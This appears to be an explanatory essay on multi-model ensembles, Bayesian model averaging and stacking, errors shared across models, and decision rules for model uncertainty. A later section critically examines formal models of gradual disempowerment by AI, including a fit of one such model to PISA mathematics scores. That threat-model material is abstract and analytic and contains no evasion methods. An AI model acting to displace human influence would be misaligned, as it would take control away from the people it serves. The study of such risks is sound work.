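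Ten indicators, their squares and their pairwise products give 65 candidate terms per equation, but there are at most 21 yearly observations to fit them to. Many explanations therefore fit the data, and the penalty selects a simple one, which need not match how Europe works.

The penalty also cannot separate feedback from driving. In the solar example, x and u become the same series once both are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Assigning the effect to x, to u or to a mix of the two gives the same fit and the same penalty, so the choice depends on incidental details such as the order in which the software processes the terms. The real indicators are not identical, but several rise steadily together, so small irregularities may decide which one the method selects. Indicators may also share a cause outside the dataset. Economic growth, for instance, is not one of the ten indicators, but it could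 raise both life satisfaction and spending on green research.

Roman and colleagues describe the links as hypotheses, not forecasts, and warn against reading the coefficients as precise causal estimates. They also explain that their diagram leaves out links that were statistically detectable but hard to interpret, so it partly reflects their own judgement. Yet they suggest that investment in education and health could speed up innovation by improving wellbeing. That advice may be sound, but it depends on wellbeing causing innovation, which these data cannot establish.

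The study can provide a short list of loops that are compatible with the European record and worth testing. Policy had a comparatively weak role in the fitted equations, which Roman and colleagues attribute to coarse data and the lack of large policy shocks in the period. The policy index rose in almost a straight line, so its effects were hard to separate from those of anything else that rose steadily. They propose applying the method to Austria next, to see whether the same links appear there. A comparison of several countries that tightened or relaxed their policies at different times would be a stronger test.

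## Multi-model ensembles and the error their members share

When several structures fit the same history, a modeller can run all of them instead of choosing one. A multi-model ensemble is a set of structurally different models whose forecasts the modeller compares or combines. Weather centres, epidemiologists and central banks use them, and the combined forecast is often better than most of the individual forecasts. However, combining models cannot remove an error they all make, and a modeller cannot use past accuracy to rank models that have forecast equally well.

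### Two kinds of ensemble

"Ensemble" can also mean many runs of one model with different parameter values, which shows parameter uncertainty rather than structural uncertainty. In the solar-panel town, the filter that left out advertising, the real cause of the growth, estimated the feedback strength f at 0.15 after ten years, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Running its model with values of f from the 95% range gives forecasts that 29% to 37% of households will have panels ten years later. The range stays the same if advertising stops, because advertising has no effect in this model at any value of f. Adding a model in which advertising drives sales extends the range down to 8%, the correct forecast if advertising stops.

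Peatier, Sanderson and Terray, in *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, show how to separate the two uncertainties in a real model. They ran 102 versions of the atmospheric part of a French climate model, varying 30 parameters. They used the differences between the versions to extract the spatial patterns that parameter changes can produce. They then split each version's squared error into a part that these patterns can describe and a remainder that no mixture of them can remove. The remainder is evidence of structural error, but it is probably an underestimate, because parameters can also absorb structural error, as they did in the door-count example.

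A structural ensemble shows how much an answer depends on the choice of equations, but it includes only equations that someone has written down, so its range is not a confidence interval.

### Bayesian model averaging

The standard way to combine models is Bayesian model averaging, which gives each model a weight equal to its probability of being the true one. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, set out the version for data that arrive one at a time. Let w_{t,k} be the weight of model k after t observations. By Bayes' rule, the next observation multiplies this weight by the probability density that the model gave to that observation in advance. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one again:

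w_{t+1,k} = w_{t,k} · p_k(y_{t+1} | y_1, …, y_t) / Σ_j w_{t,j} · p_j(y_{t+1} | y_1, …, y_t)

Suppose two Kalman filters with different models of the shopping centre start with equal weights and forecast 170 and 180 people, both with an innovation variance of 125. The camera shows 180. The first model's forecast density at 180 is exp(−10²/250) = 0.67 times the second's, so the weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The combined forecast for the next hour mixes the two models' forecast distributions in those proportions.

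After many updates, a model's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the product of all its one-step densities. That product includes the earliest forecasts, which depend heavily on the priors for the model's parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 barely affects the estimate but divides the model's probability by about ten.

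### Why the weights collapse

Because the densities multiply, small differences in accuracy soon produce extreme weights. If one model's log density is higher than another's by an average of 0.1 nats per observation (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), and both models state their uncertainty correctly, the first model's typical forecast error is about 10% smaller. After 50 observations, the expected log odds are 5, which gives odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. After 100 observations, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. These odds only compare the models with each other, so they can become this extreme even if both models are wrong.

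An example from Yao and colleagues has exactly this advantage. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidate models are also normal with variance 1, with integer means from 1 to 8. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is half the squared difference in means, which is 0.08 for the model centred on 3 and 0.18 for the one centred on 4. In the long run, the model centred on 3 receives all the weight, even though its mean is wrong.

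The weights can also collapse onto the worse model in the short run. The log odds in favour of the better model change by 3.5 − y with each observation y, so after 50 observations they have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 7.1. In about 13% of datasets, the odds then exceed 20 to 1 in favour of the worse model, which is centred on 4.

Bayesian averaging eventually puts nearly all its weight on one model, even though a mixture of wrong models can forecast better than any one of them. This collapse is harmless if the aim is only to keep up with the best single model. With K models and equal starting weights, the total log score of the average never falls more than log K behind that of the best member. For eight models this is 2.1 nats, however long the record.

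### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the best combined forecasts. For a time series, it maximises

Σ_t log Σ_k w_k · p_k(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

over weights that are non-negative and add up to one. (For data without a time order, Yao and colleagues instead predict each observation from all the others.) Waxman and colleagues show that Bayesian averaging acts as an optimiser of a different total, Σ_t Σ_k w_k log p_k, which is always largest with all the weight on one model. The logarithm and the average have changed places, as they did between the ordinary Bayesian filter and the predictively oriented one.

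In the example with eight normal distributions, stacking with unlimited data puts about 62% of the weight on the model centred on 3 and 38% on the one centred on 4. The mixture's divergence from the truth is about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the best single model. Both models are wrong, so the weights are not probabilities of being right.

Duplicate models also affect the two methods differently. After 15 observations, typical odds are 4.5 to 1 in favour of the model centred on 3. If ten research groups each submit the model centred on 4, and every submission starts with the same weight, the odds become 2.2 to 1 in favour of the model centred on 4. Yao and colleagues point out that adding copies does not change the stacked forecast, because it does not enlarge the set of possible mixtures.

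Waxman and colleagues tested Bayesian averaging and stacking on simulated data that depended on 15 weak predictors. When each of 15 models contained only one predictor, Bayesian averaging put almost all its weight on a single model, while stacking kept a mixture and forecast much better. When the set included the true model, stacking did almost as well as Bayesian averaging. Stacking's gains on real data were often smaller. With 100 models of US share prices, the median log score was 3.46 for the best stacking methods and 3.44 for Bayesian averaging.

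Stacking needs enough data to estimate each model's forecast accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that these estimates were poor when a model had fewer than five observations per parameter, which limits a model to four parameters if there are 20 annual observations. The weights also depend on the forecast horizon, so weights calculated from one-step forecasts may be wrong for ten-year forecasts.

### Letting old evidence fade

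Both methods can be slow to adjust when a different model becomes the best one. If the first model leads by 0.1 nats per observation for 50 observations and then trails by the same amount, Bayesian averaging needs another 50 observations to bring the odds back to even. Software may also round a very small weight down to zero, and then no later evidence can restore that model.

Dynamic model averaging addresses this with a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1. Before each update, it raises every weight to the power λ and rescales them, which multiplies the log odds by λ. With a steady advantage of a nats per observation, the log odds settle at

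a / (1 − λ)

For a = 0.1 and λ = 0.95, this is 2, so the odds level off at 7.4 to 1 instead of growing without limit. If the advantage reverses after 50 observations, the odds are even again after about 13 more. As with a drifting parameter, the modeller must choose how quickly to discount old observations. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* describes a second use of this discounting. Dividing a parameter's variance by λ before each update keeps the estimates within each model adaptable.

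Other methods let stacking weights change over time. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) recomputes them at every step, and *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) treats them as a hidden state and tracks them with a particle filter. On data from a robot arm whose movements changed over time, Waxman and colleagues report average log scores of 0.61 for Bayesian averaging, 0.69 for dynamic averaging and 0.73 for a stacking method that discounts the past.

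Adaptable weights improve forecasts in a changing world, but they hide evidence of structural error, because a shift in weight from one model to another may mean either that the world has changed or that each model is wrong under different conditions.

### The error that averaging leaves

Averaging works because errors in different directions cancel, so it cannot help with errors that the models share. Suppose N models have errors with mean zero and variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. We can then write each model's error as a shared part with variance ρσ² plus an independent part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², a decomposition that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses for language models. Averaging leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the independent part by N. The error variance of the average is therefore

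σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ten models and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the error variance of the average is 64% of a single model's variance σ², so its typical error is only 20% smaller. Averaging these ten models reduces the error variance as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones would, and a thousand such models would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

Correlated errors also make the spread between models misleading. The variance between the models is (1 − ρ)σ², so higher correlation makes them agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate. If an analyst uses the average of ten models plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of their spread as a 95% range, the range contains the truth about 88% of the time when the correlation is 0.6 and about 67% when it is 0.8.

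Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured such correlations among models that forecast Covid-19 cases in the United States. The average was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within groups was 0.82, so the ensemble contained only a few distinct kinds of model.

An evaluation of forecasts of Covid-19 deaths between April 2020 and November 2021 compared each model with a simple forecast that nothing would change. The median model's error was 87% of the simple forecast's, the best model's was 67% and the 28-model ensemble's was 66%. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula predicts an ensemble error of about 68% for 28 models of median accuracy, while independent errors would have given 16%. The close match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases rather than deaths and the models were not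 equally accurate.

The small margin over the best model understates the ensemble's value, since nobody knew in advance which model would be best. But ensembles do not always rank first. The US influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022.

Beating the average member is much weaker evidence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that the ensemble mean's advantage over the average member follows from algebra when the measure is squared error. If the truth is 20 and two models predict 10 and 14, both err in the same direction, yet their average of 12 has a squared error of 64, while the mean of their squared errors is 68.

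Weights can make matters worse if they ignore correlation. *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) simulated estimators of unequal accuracy and compared two weighting methods with the best single estimator. One method weighted each estimator by the inverse of its mean squared error, as if the errors were independent. The other used regression, which takes their correlation into account. The reductions in average error were as follows:

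| Correlation of errors | Weights that ignore correlation | Weights that allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | −4.8% | 1.7% |

In a two-model ensemble, including the less accurate model helps only if the correlation between the models' errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. A model whose errors are typically 25% larger than the other's should therefore get no weight once the correlation reaches 0.8.

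### Where shared error comes from

Climate scientists have struggled with this problem for years. According to Manski, the models in a study usually come from whichever teams choose to take part, a practice that the climate scientist Reto Knutti called "model democracy". Dudley and Eisenberg cite climate forecasting as an example of a field that deliberately combines different methods, but letting teams volunteer does not ensure that their methods differ. Peatier and colleagues cite evidence that some models in a recent international comparison were too hot, so weighting every model equally could exaggerate future warming.

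Suppose six of ten climate models share most of their code and predict 4 degrees of warming, while the other four predict 3. The simple average is 3.6 degrees, but counting the six as one model gives 3.2. The lower figure is better if the six agree because of a mistake in their shared code, but the higher one is better if they agree because that code is right. We can't determine which is the case from the predictions alone. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) notes that climate researchers increasingly weight models by past performance or independence. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in a passage quoted in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), found "no universal, robust method" for weighting them.

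Models can also share an error without sharing code, if their builders all leave out the same thing. Most models of the West African Ebola epidemic left out changes in people's behaviour and the clustering of infections in households, both of which slowed growth after a few rounds of transmission. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, attribute the models' overestimates partly to these omissions. The average of forecasts that are all too high is also too high. Models that allowed for slower growth forecast much better, but they became available only late in the epidemic.

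Chowell and colleagues still recommend ensembles because they limit the damage from any one model, and they want the members to include models that depart from standard theory. The formula supports including models with different errors. With ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding an eleventh with the same correlation lowers the error variance of the average from 0.640σ² to 0.636σ². Adding an equally accurate model with independent errors would lower it to 0.54σ² with equal weights, or to 0.39σ² if the new model were given the best weight.

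Language models now make it easy to produce more candidate models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) uses stacking to combine statistical models written by a language model, because there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them. But the additional candidates may not be independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small language models for rough numerical estimates and compared their errors across 105 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Errors in the scientific models that language models write could be more or less correlated than errors in these numerical estimates.

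### Models that forecast equally well but disagree about an intervention

Weighting by accuracy cannot distinguish two models that always give the same forecast. In the solar-panel town, the model in which neighbours copy each other and the model in which advertising drives sales assign the same density to every observation. In Bayesian averaging the equal densities cancel, so the weights stay at their starting values. Stacking gives every set of weights the same score, so its answer depends on incidental details of the software. Dynamic averaging slowly moves the weights towards equality, but only because it discounts the modeller's prior, not because of any evidence in the data.

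Suppose the town council wants more solar panels. Its budget can pay for free panels for 1% of households, or for an advertising campaign that, if advertising works, would sell panels to an extra 0.3% of households every year. It can also split the money, and each measure's effect is proportional to what the council spends on it. The extra share of households with panels after ten years, in percentage points, would be:

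| Plan | If neighbours copy each other | If advertising drives sales | Average with equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free panels only | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Advertising only | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Half on each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds on free panels | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Averaging favours spending everything on free panels if the council gives the copying model a weight above one-third. That weight comes entirely from the council's prior. Neither model predicts the average of 2.5 points.

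Averaging does have the advantage of accounting for the size of each consequence, so a model with little weight can still determine the policy if its predicted outcome is bad enough. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, used this to explain why the US central bank was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s. In their account, the bank updated the probabilities of three rival models of inflation and unemployment. By then the data strongly favoured the model in which low inflation was the best policy, but the other two still implied that such a policy would be very damaging.

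Reporting each model separately, as in the first two columns, requires no weights. The council can see that the choice depends on whether people copy their neighbours, which it could investigate. But separate results give the council no guidance on what to do in the meantime, and they become hard to read with dozens of models.

The third approach is to look for a plan that does reasonably well under every model. Maximin picks the plan with the best worst case, which here is half on each. Minimax regret measures how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each model. This shortfall is called regret, and the council picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which spends two-thirds on free panels. Manski argues for such mixed plans because they limit the loss from either mistake.

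These rules need no weights, but they depend on which models are in the set. Under the third explanation for the town's growth, in which falling prices raise both sales and advertising, free panels would add 1.0 point and advertising nothing. Including this model changes the maximin plan to spending everything on free panels but leaves the minimax-regret plan the same. In other cases, a single implausible model could change the minimax-regret plan too, because the rule gives it as much influence as any other.

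Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a compromise in which the decision-maker gives each model a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one. The rule multiplies each model's regret by its degree of membership. If the council gives the copying model 1 and the advertising model 0.5, and leaves out the third, the best share for free panels rises from 67% to 80%. The choice of degrees of membership is still subjective.

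Dominitz and Manski's proposal also allows for the possibility that no model on the list is right. They point out that earlier work applying minimax regret to climate policy assumed, without good reason, that one of six climate models was correct. In Cogley and Sargent's study, two of the three models did not yet exist in 1960, when the analysis begins, so they gave each of the two a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski would instead include an unnamed "none of these" and ask the decision-maker to set limits on how well or badly each action could turn out in that case. This openly acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, but someone still has to justify the limits.

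Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, deal with the same possibility by considering probability distributions that none of the models produces. Their basic rule values an action by

min over p of { E_p[u] + (1/λ) · D(p) }

where u is the benefit of the action, p is any distribution of outcomes and D(p) is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nearest model. The rule looks for the worst distribution but penalises distributions far from every model. A larger λ (no relation to the forgetting factor) weakens the penalty and so expresses more fear that the models are wrong. With a single model and λ = 0.5, a plan with equal chances of gaining 0 or 4 points is worth 1.1 points instead of its average of 2, so a certain gain of 1.5 would be preferable.

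They applied rules of this kind to ten climate-economy models, which combined five models of the cost of cutting emissions with two accounts of climate damage. Greater concern about misspecification led to stricter limits on total emissions and less room for exceeding them temporarily. The penalty in these rules assumes that the truth is probably close to at least one of the models. If all ten omit the same important mechanism, they may all be far from the truth, and the rules will give the truth little influence.

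The choice of plan also affects what the council can learn. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* describes how a mistaken belief can survive because the policy based on it never produces the data that would refute it. A council that believes in copying and only gives away panels will never find out whether advertising works. Splitting the budget evenly across the town has a similar drawback, because the gain after ten years is 2.0 points under both models and so can't show which one is right.

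The council could instead spend the two halves of the money in different districts, with free panels in one half of the town and advertising in the other. The expected gain for the whole town is still 2.0 points under either model. If neighbours copy each other, the district with free panels would be ahead by 2.0 points after five years, and the district with advertising would not be ahead at all. If advertising drives sales, the free-panel district would be ahead by 1.0 point and the advertising district by 1.5. This works only if people rarely copy neighbours or see advertisements across the boundary.

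## Filtering a model of AI-driven disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies and has no precedent, so a modeller cannot compare policies the way a town can by trying them in different districts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and governments have served people's interests partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. They expect this dependence to weaken as AI replaces both, and people to lose influence even without a sudden AI takeover. They add that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence". The modeller therefore has no data from the most important case, a society that no longer depends on people.

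### The hypothesis as causal links

The argument contains at least six links that a modeller could write as equations:

| Cause | Effect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, more capable AI | Less human work | Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't |
| Less human work | Less consumer influence | Households earn less, so their wishes shape less of what the economy produces |
| Less human work | Less responsive governments | States that live on taxes from AI profits need their citizens less |
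| Expected automation | Less investment in human skills | Training for a job that may disappear doesn't pay |
| AI-made culture | Culture less suited to people | Ideas can spread without human hosts |
| Corporate wealth from AI | Policies and opinions that favour more AI | Companies use their profits to influence both |

Some of these links form feedback loops. Lower investment in skills makes automation more likely, and policies that favour AI increase the wealth that paid for them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws the economic part as a flowchart from AI capability to people who cannot afford basic needs. A flowchart shows the direction of each link, but a model also needs each link's coupling strength.

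All six links in the model push in the same direction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the risk. They leave out conflict, organised resistance and people's changing interpretations of events, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation but argue that AI weakens them. The dispute is partly about whether people resist more as they lose influence, because they have more to object to, or less, because they have fewer means of resisting. Data can help to settle this only if the model has a term for resistance.

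### Models that contain equations

A few researchers have written some of these links as equations, but none appears to have run such a model through a filter.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, quote a formula for the link from labour's share of income to government revenue. If capital's share is a, and e describes how sensitive the taxable labour base is, the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP, is

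(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

With e = 0.5, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 50% lowers this ceiling from 46% to 40% of GDP. The formula has no hidden state that changes over time, so a filter would have nothing to track.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that focus on visible crises, lose the capacity to plan and hand more decisions to AI. In its simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These timescales were not estimated by fitting the model to data.

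Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, link human thinking (H), the quality of data and the capability of AI models. Their equation for human thinking is

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

Here dH/dt is the rate at which H changes, u is the degree to which people leave their thinking to AI, and r is outside support such as education. Wu and colleagues describe a closed loop, but the influence in their model runs only from human thinking to AI, because AI capability does not appear in this equation and the modeller sets u. With u fixed, the three equations are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is stable for any u above zero. They therefore have no tipping point, and the critical threshold the paper reports is the steepest part of a smooth curve. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual, without quantitative validation.

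### The enrichment paradox

The most useful test case is Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, because they fitted part of their model to a time series. It has two variables, both between 0 and 1: human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. If everyone feels the same social pressure, the equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

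In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at a rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The small constant ε, set to 0.01, lets people relearn even when they have no skill left. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability K exceeds people's own (at a rate set by γ) and when others delegate (at a rate set by δ). The two equations form a loop, because delegation erodes skill, which makes further delegation more attractive.

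Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K, with random variation between individuals. Average final capability was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where the decline is steepest. The name comes from an ecological paradox in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

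The second equation shows how much of this collapse follows from the assumptions. With the paper's standard values, γ = δ = 0.5, delegation grows whenever H is less than K + D. Since H cannot exceed 1, delegation keeps growing once D is above 1 − K. That is 15% of tasks for K = 0.85 and 10% for K = 0.90, which is about where the simulated people start. They also start with a capability of about 0.8, just below the threshold. When Park and colleagues varied the rates, the social pressure and the range of tasks AI can do, the threshold moved only between about 0.82 and 0.92. But they did not vary the starting values, which probably also affect it.

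Park and colleagues connect K to real systems by dividing an AI model's benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, so society would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The simulation measures time in steps, not years, so it gives no date by which the collapse should be visible.

### What the fit to school results tested

Park and colleagues fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, taken from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They report that it explains 94.6% of the variation (R² = 0.946) with three parameters: α = 0.013, β = 0.004 and a factor of 787 that converts capability into PISA points.

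This fit used only the first equation and left out the second, which contains K, γ and δ. Park and colleagues set D to each country's rate of internet adoption, which ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden. Adoption could therefore affect capability but not the reverse, so the fit did not test the loop between them.

Without the second equation, there is no sudden collapse either. For any fixed D below 1, the first equation leads to a single stable level of capability. At the simulation's rates, this level falls smoothly from 0.75 when people delegate 30% of tasks to 0.41 at 50% and 0.02 at 70%, whatever the value of K. Even a perfect fit would be equally compatible with adoption that depends only on prices.

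The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation is between countries whose scores were always far apart. Together with the reported Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it implies a typical error of about 12 points, in scores with an overall standard deviation of about 52. A forecast that every country keeps its first score would be equally accurate if later scores typically differed from the first by 12 points.

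The BIC measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each parameter, with lower scores being better. The model scored 521, against 547 for exponential decay with 16 parameters and 541 for separate straight lines with 30. But the parameter counts for the other two include a starting level for each country. The model, a differential equation, also needs 15 starting levels, which its count of three parameters leaves out. Including them would add 69 points to the penalty and put the model last, unless estimating them also improved its fit considerably.

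Park and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a similar measure, to compare models on the seven average scores for the whole OECD. Their model beat exponential decay by 4.6 units and logistic decay, an S-shaped decline, by only 1.7, which corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1. Their model also used the adoption series as an input, while the rivals used only the date. The seven scores could not identify the learning rate α, since values from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted equally well.

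Park and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that "current evidence supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions", and they call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the form of the equations.

Even the support for the decay rates is limited. Besides the PISA fit, they estimated β in four settings from one observation each, using

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

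In one experiment, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later unassisted exam than students without it. Over four sessions, this gives a β of 0.047 per session. But these students may have learned less without forgetting anything. The formula has no term for learning, so the whole difference is included in β.

### How the model fares on PISA 2025

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, published in September 2026, reports an average mathematics score of 463 across OECD countries, the lowest so far and 9 points below 2022.

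The model correctly predicts that scores fall, but not by how much. Even if people delegate everything, the first equation limits the annual decline to β times the current score. If β is 0.004 per year, a score of 472 can fall by at most 472 × 0.004 × 3, or 5.7 points, in three years. The fall from 489 to 472 between 2018 and 2022 had already exceeded the model's limit, at 17 points compared with a maximum of 7.8.

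The differences between countries are even harder to explain. After 2022, scores fell by 15 points in Finland and 18 in Sweden, which the model treats as high adopters, and rose by 8 in Türkiye, an early low adopter. These changes match the predicted pattern, but scores fell by only 2 points in Estonia and 1 in the United Kingdom, although most people in both countries are also online. Science scores did not change significantly, so a model of general skill loss would need a different forgetting rate for each subject.

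Park and colleagues had argued that the pandemic could not explain the whole decline, because scores had already fallen from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018. The new report weakens this argument. In a constant set of 23 OECD countries, mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Part of the earlier decline probably reflects changes in which countries the average included.

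AI may still have contributed to the latest fall. The OECD found that 46% of students in its member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Internet adoption was already near its maximum, so it could not reflect this chatbot use.

### How a filter would absorb the pandemic

Suppose an analyst turns the first equation into a sequential model and adds β to the state vector. After the 2018 results, the estimate of β is 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Let α be 0.013 and adoption 90%, and let all other sources of forecast error, including measurement noise, have a standard deviation of 3 points.

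The model forecasts a score of 483 for 2022, but the actual score is 472, an innovation of −11 points. Each increase of 0.001 in β lowers the four-year forecast by about 1.75 points, so uncertainty about β contributes 27.5 of the total variance of 36.5. The update raises β to 0.0087 and cuts its standard deviation to 0.0015. If the real cause was a one-off loss of 11 points during school closures, the old value of β was right, but it is now more than three standard deviations below the new estimate.

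The 2025 score seems to confirm the mistake. With the new β, the model forecasts between 462 and 464, depending on how much of the remaining error is measurement noise, and the actual score is 463. With β still at 0.004, the model would have forecast 468 from the 2022 score. An analyst who looks only at forecast accuracy would conclude that dependence on technology has doubled the rate of forgetting.

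Other explanations fit the same numbers. The OECD links the decline in reading, which is related to the trend in mathematics, to weaker attention, more classroom disruption and persistent absence since the pandemic. The length of school closures alone does not explain the decline. Sweden kept its schools open during the peak in early 2020 and its reading score fell 21 points, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change. K-12 Dive reports that mathematics scores in the United States fell 13 points in the 2022 results and then held steady, which looks more like a single shock than steady forgetting.

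β would also absorb the effects of curriculum changes. Ashman (2026), in *A first look at PISA 2025*, points out that England's results have broadly held since 2022 while Scotland and Wales have continued to decline in reading and mathematics. He links the difference to England's more traditional curriculum. The comparison does not prove him right, but a filter with a separate β for each nation would represent the difference only as faster forgetting among Scottish and Welsh students.

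The error has a larger effect on longer-range forecasts. The raised β gives a score of about 437 for 2033, compared with 452 for the original value. PISA now takes place every four years instead of three, so the filter will have one new observation before then, in 2029.

### A harmful effect by assumption

In the first equation, more delegation lowers capability for all positive values of α and β, because it reduces practice and increases forgetting. Trials of AI tutors in 2026 found effects in both directions.

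*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains from Khan Academy lessons with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to the gains without one. Students seldom used the tutor.

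Fitting a model with one coefficient for AI use to the first two results, weighted equally, would give an estimated loss of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is close to no effect and matches neither result. The average is only illustrative because the two trials measured different outcomes, but the model evidently lacks a variable for how students use AI.

Park and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing using AI from delegating to it. In the GPT-4 experiment, a version that gave hints without answers eliminated the loss, which they interpret as a lower D. But then internet adoption is a poor measure of D, because a student who works with an AI tutor every day counts as a full adopter but delegates very little. The distinction also explains only why tutored students aren't harmed. For them to learn more than others, α would have to rise with AI use, and the model doesn't link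 the two.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. The OECD (2026) reports that, in PISA 2025, students who did not use AI to draft written assignments outperformed those who did. Among frequent users, those who used AI to learn and had lessons in judging its output tended to do better than those without such lessons. These are associations, and stronger students may choose different uses. But if students moved from drafting to tutoring over several years, a filter with a drifting β could estimate that forgetting slowed and even became negative, which makes no sense as a description of memory.

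### A missing loop and an imposed one

If the loop is real and the model omits it, the model will be falsely reassuring. At the fitted rate of 0.004 a year, capability would take 173 years to halve even if people delegated everything, so an analyst could reasonably conclude that there is plenty of time. The filter would give little warning, because it takes delegation as an input and never forecasts it. If delegation accelerated because people were losing skills, the innovations would not show it.

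If the model imposes a loop that does not exist, the result may be a false alarm. Park and colleagues find that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.16 to 0.31 when K is 0.90. They estimate that this lowers productivity by about 20% on one working day in five, or 4% overall. Suppose the policy averts a loss worth 40% of output if the loop is real and achieves nothing otherwise. The policy is then worth adopting if the probability that the loop is real is above 10%. We cannot estimate that probability from a fit that did not test whether the loop exists.

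An imposed loop can also lead to the wrong remedy. A school system that blamed AI for a decline caused by absence and disruption would fix neither problem. If it banned AI tutors like the one in Sierra Leone, it would also lose their benefits.

Both errors are possible with economic data. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share is on course to be below half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) wrote that labour's share had stayed around 60% for over a century, but they used a broader measure, so the two figures don't show a ten-point fall.

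A falling labour share is what the hypothesis predicts, but at least four structures could produce it:

| What lowers labour's share | What happens if AI stops improving | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers, who then lose the power to resist further replacement | The share keeps falling | Protect workers' political and bargaining power |
| Cheaper AI replaces workers, with no further feedback | The share levels off | Retrain workers or redistribute income |
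| Large firms gain market power for reasons unrelated to AI | The share keeps falling | Promote competition |
| Profits rise in a boom before wages catch up | The share recovers | Wait |

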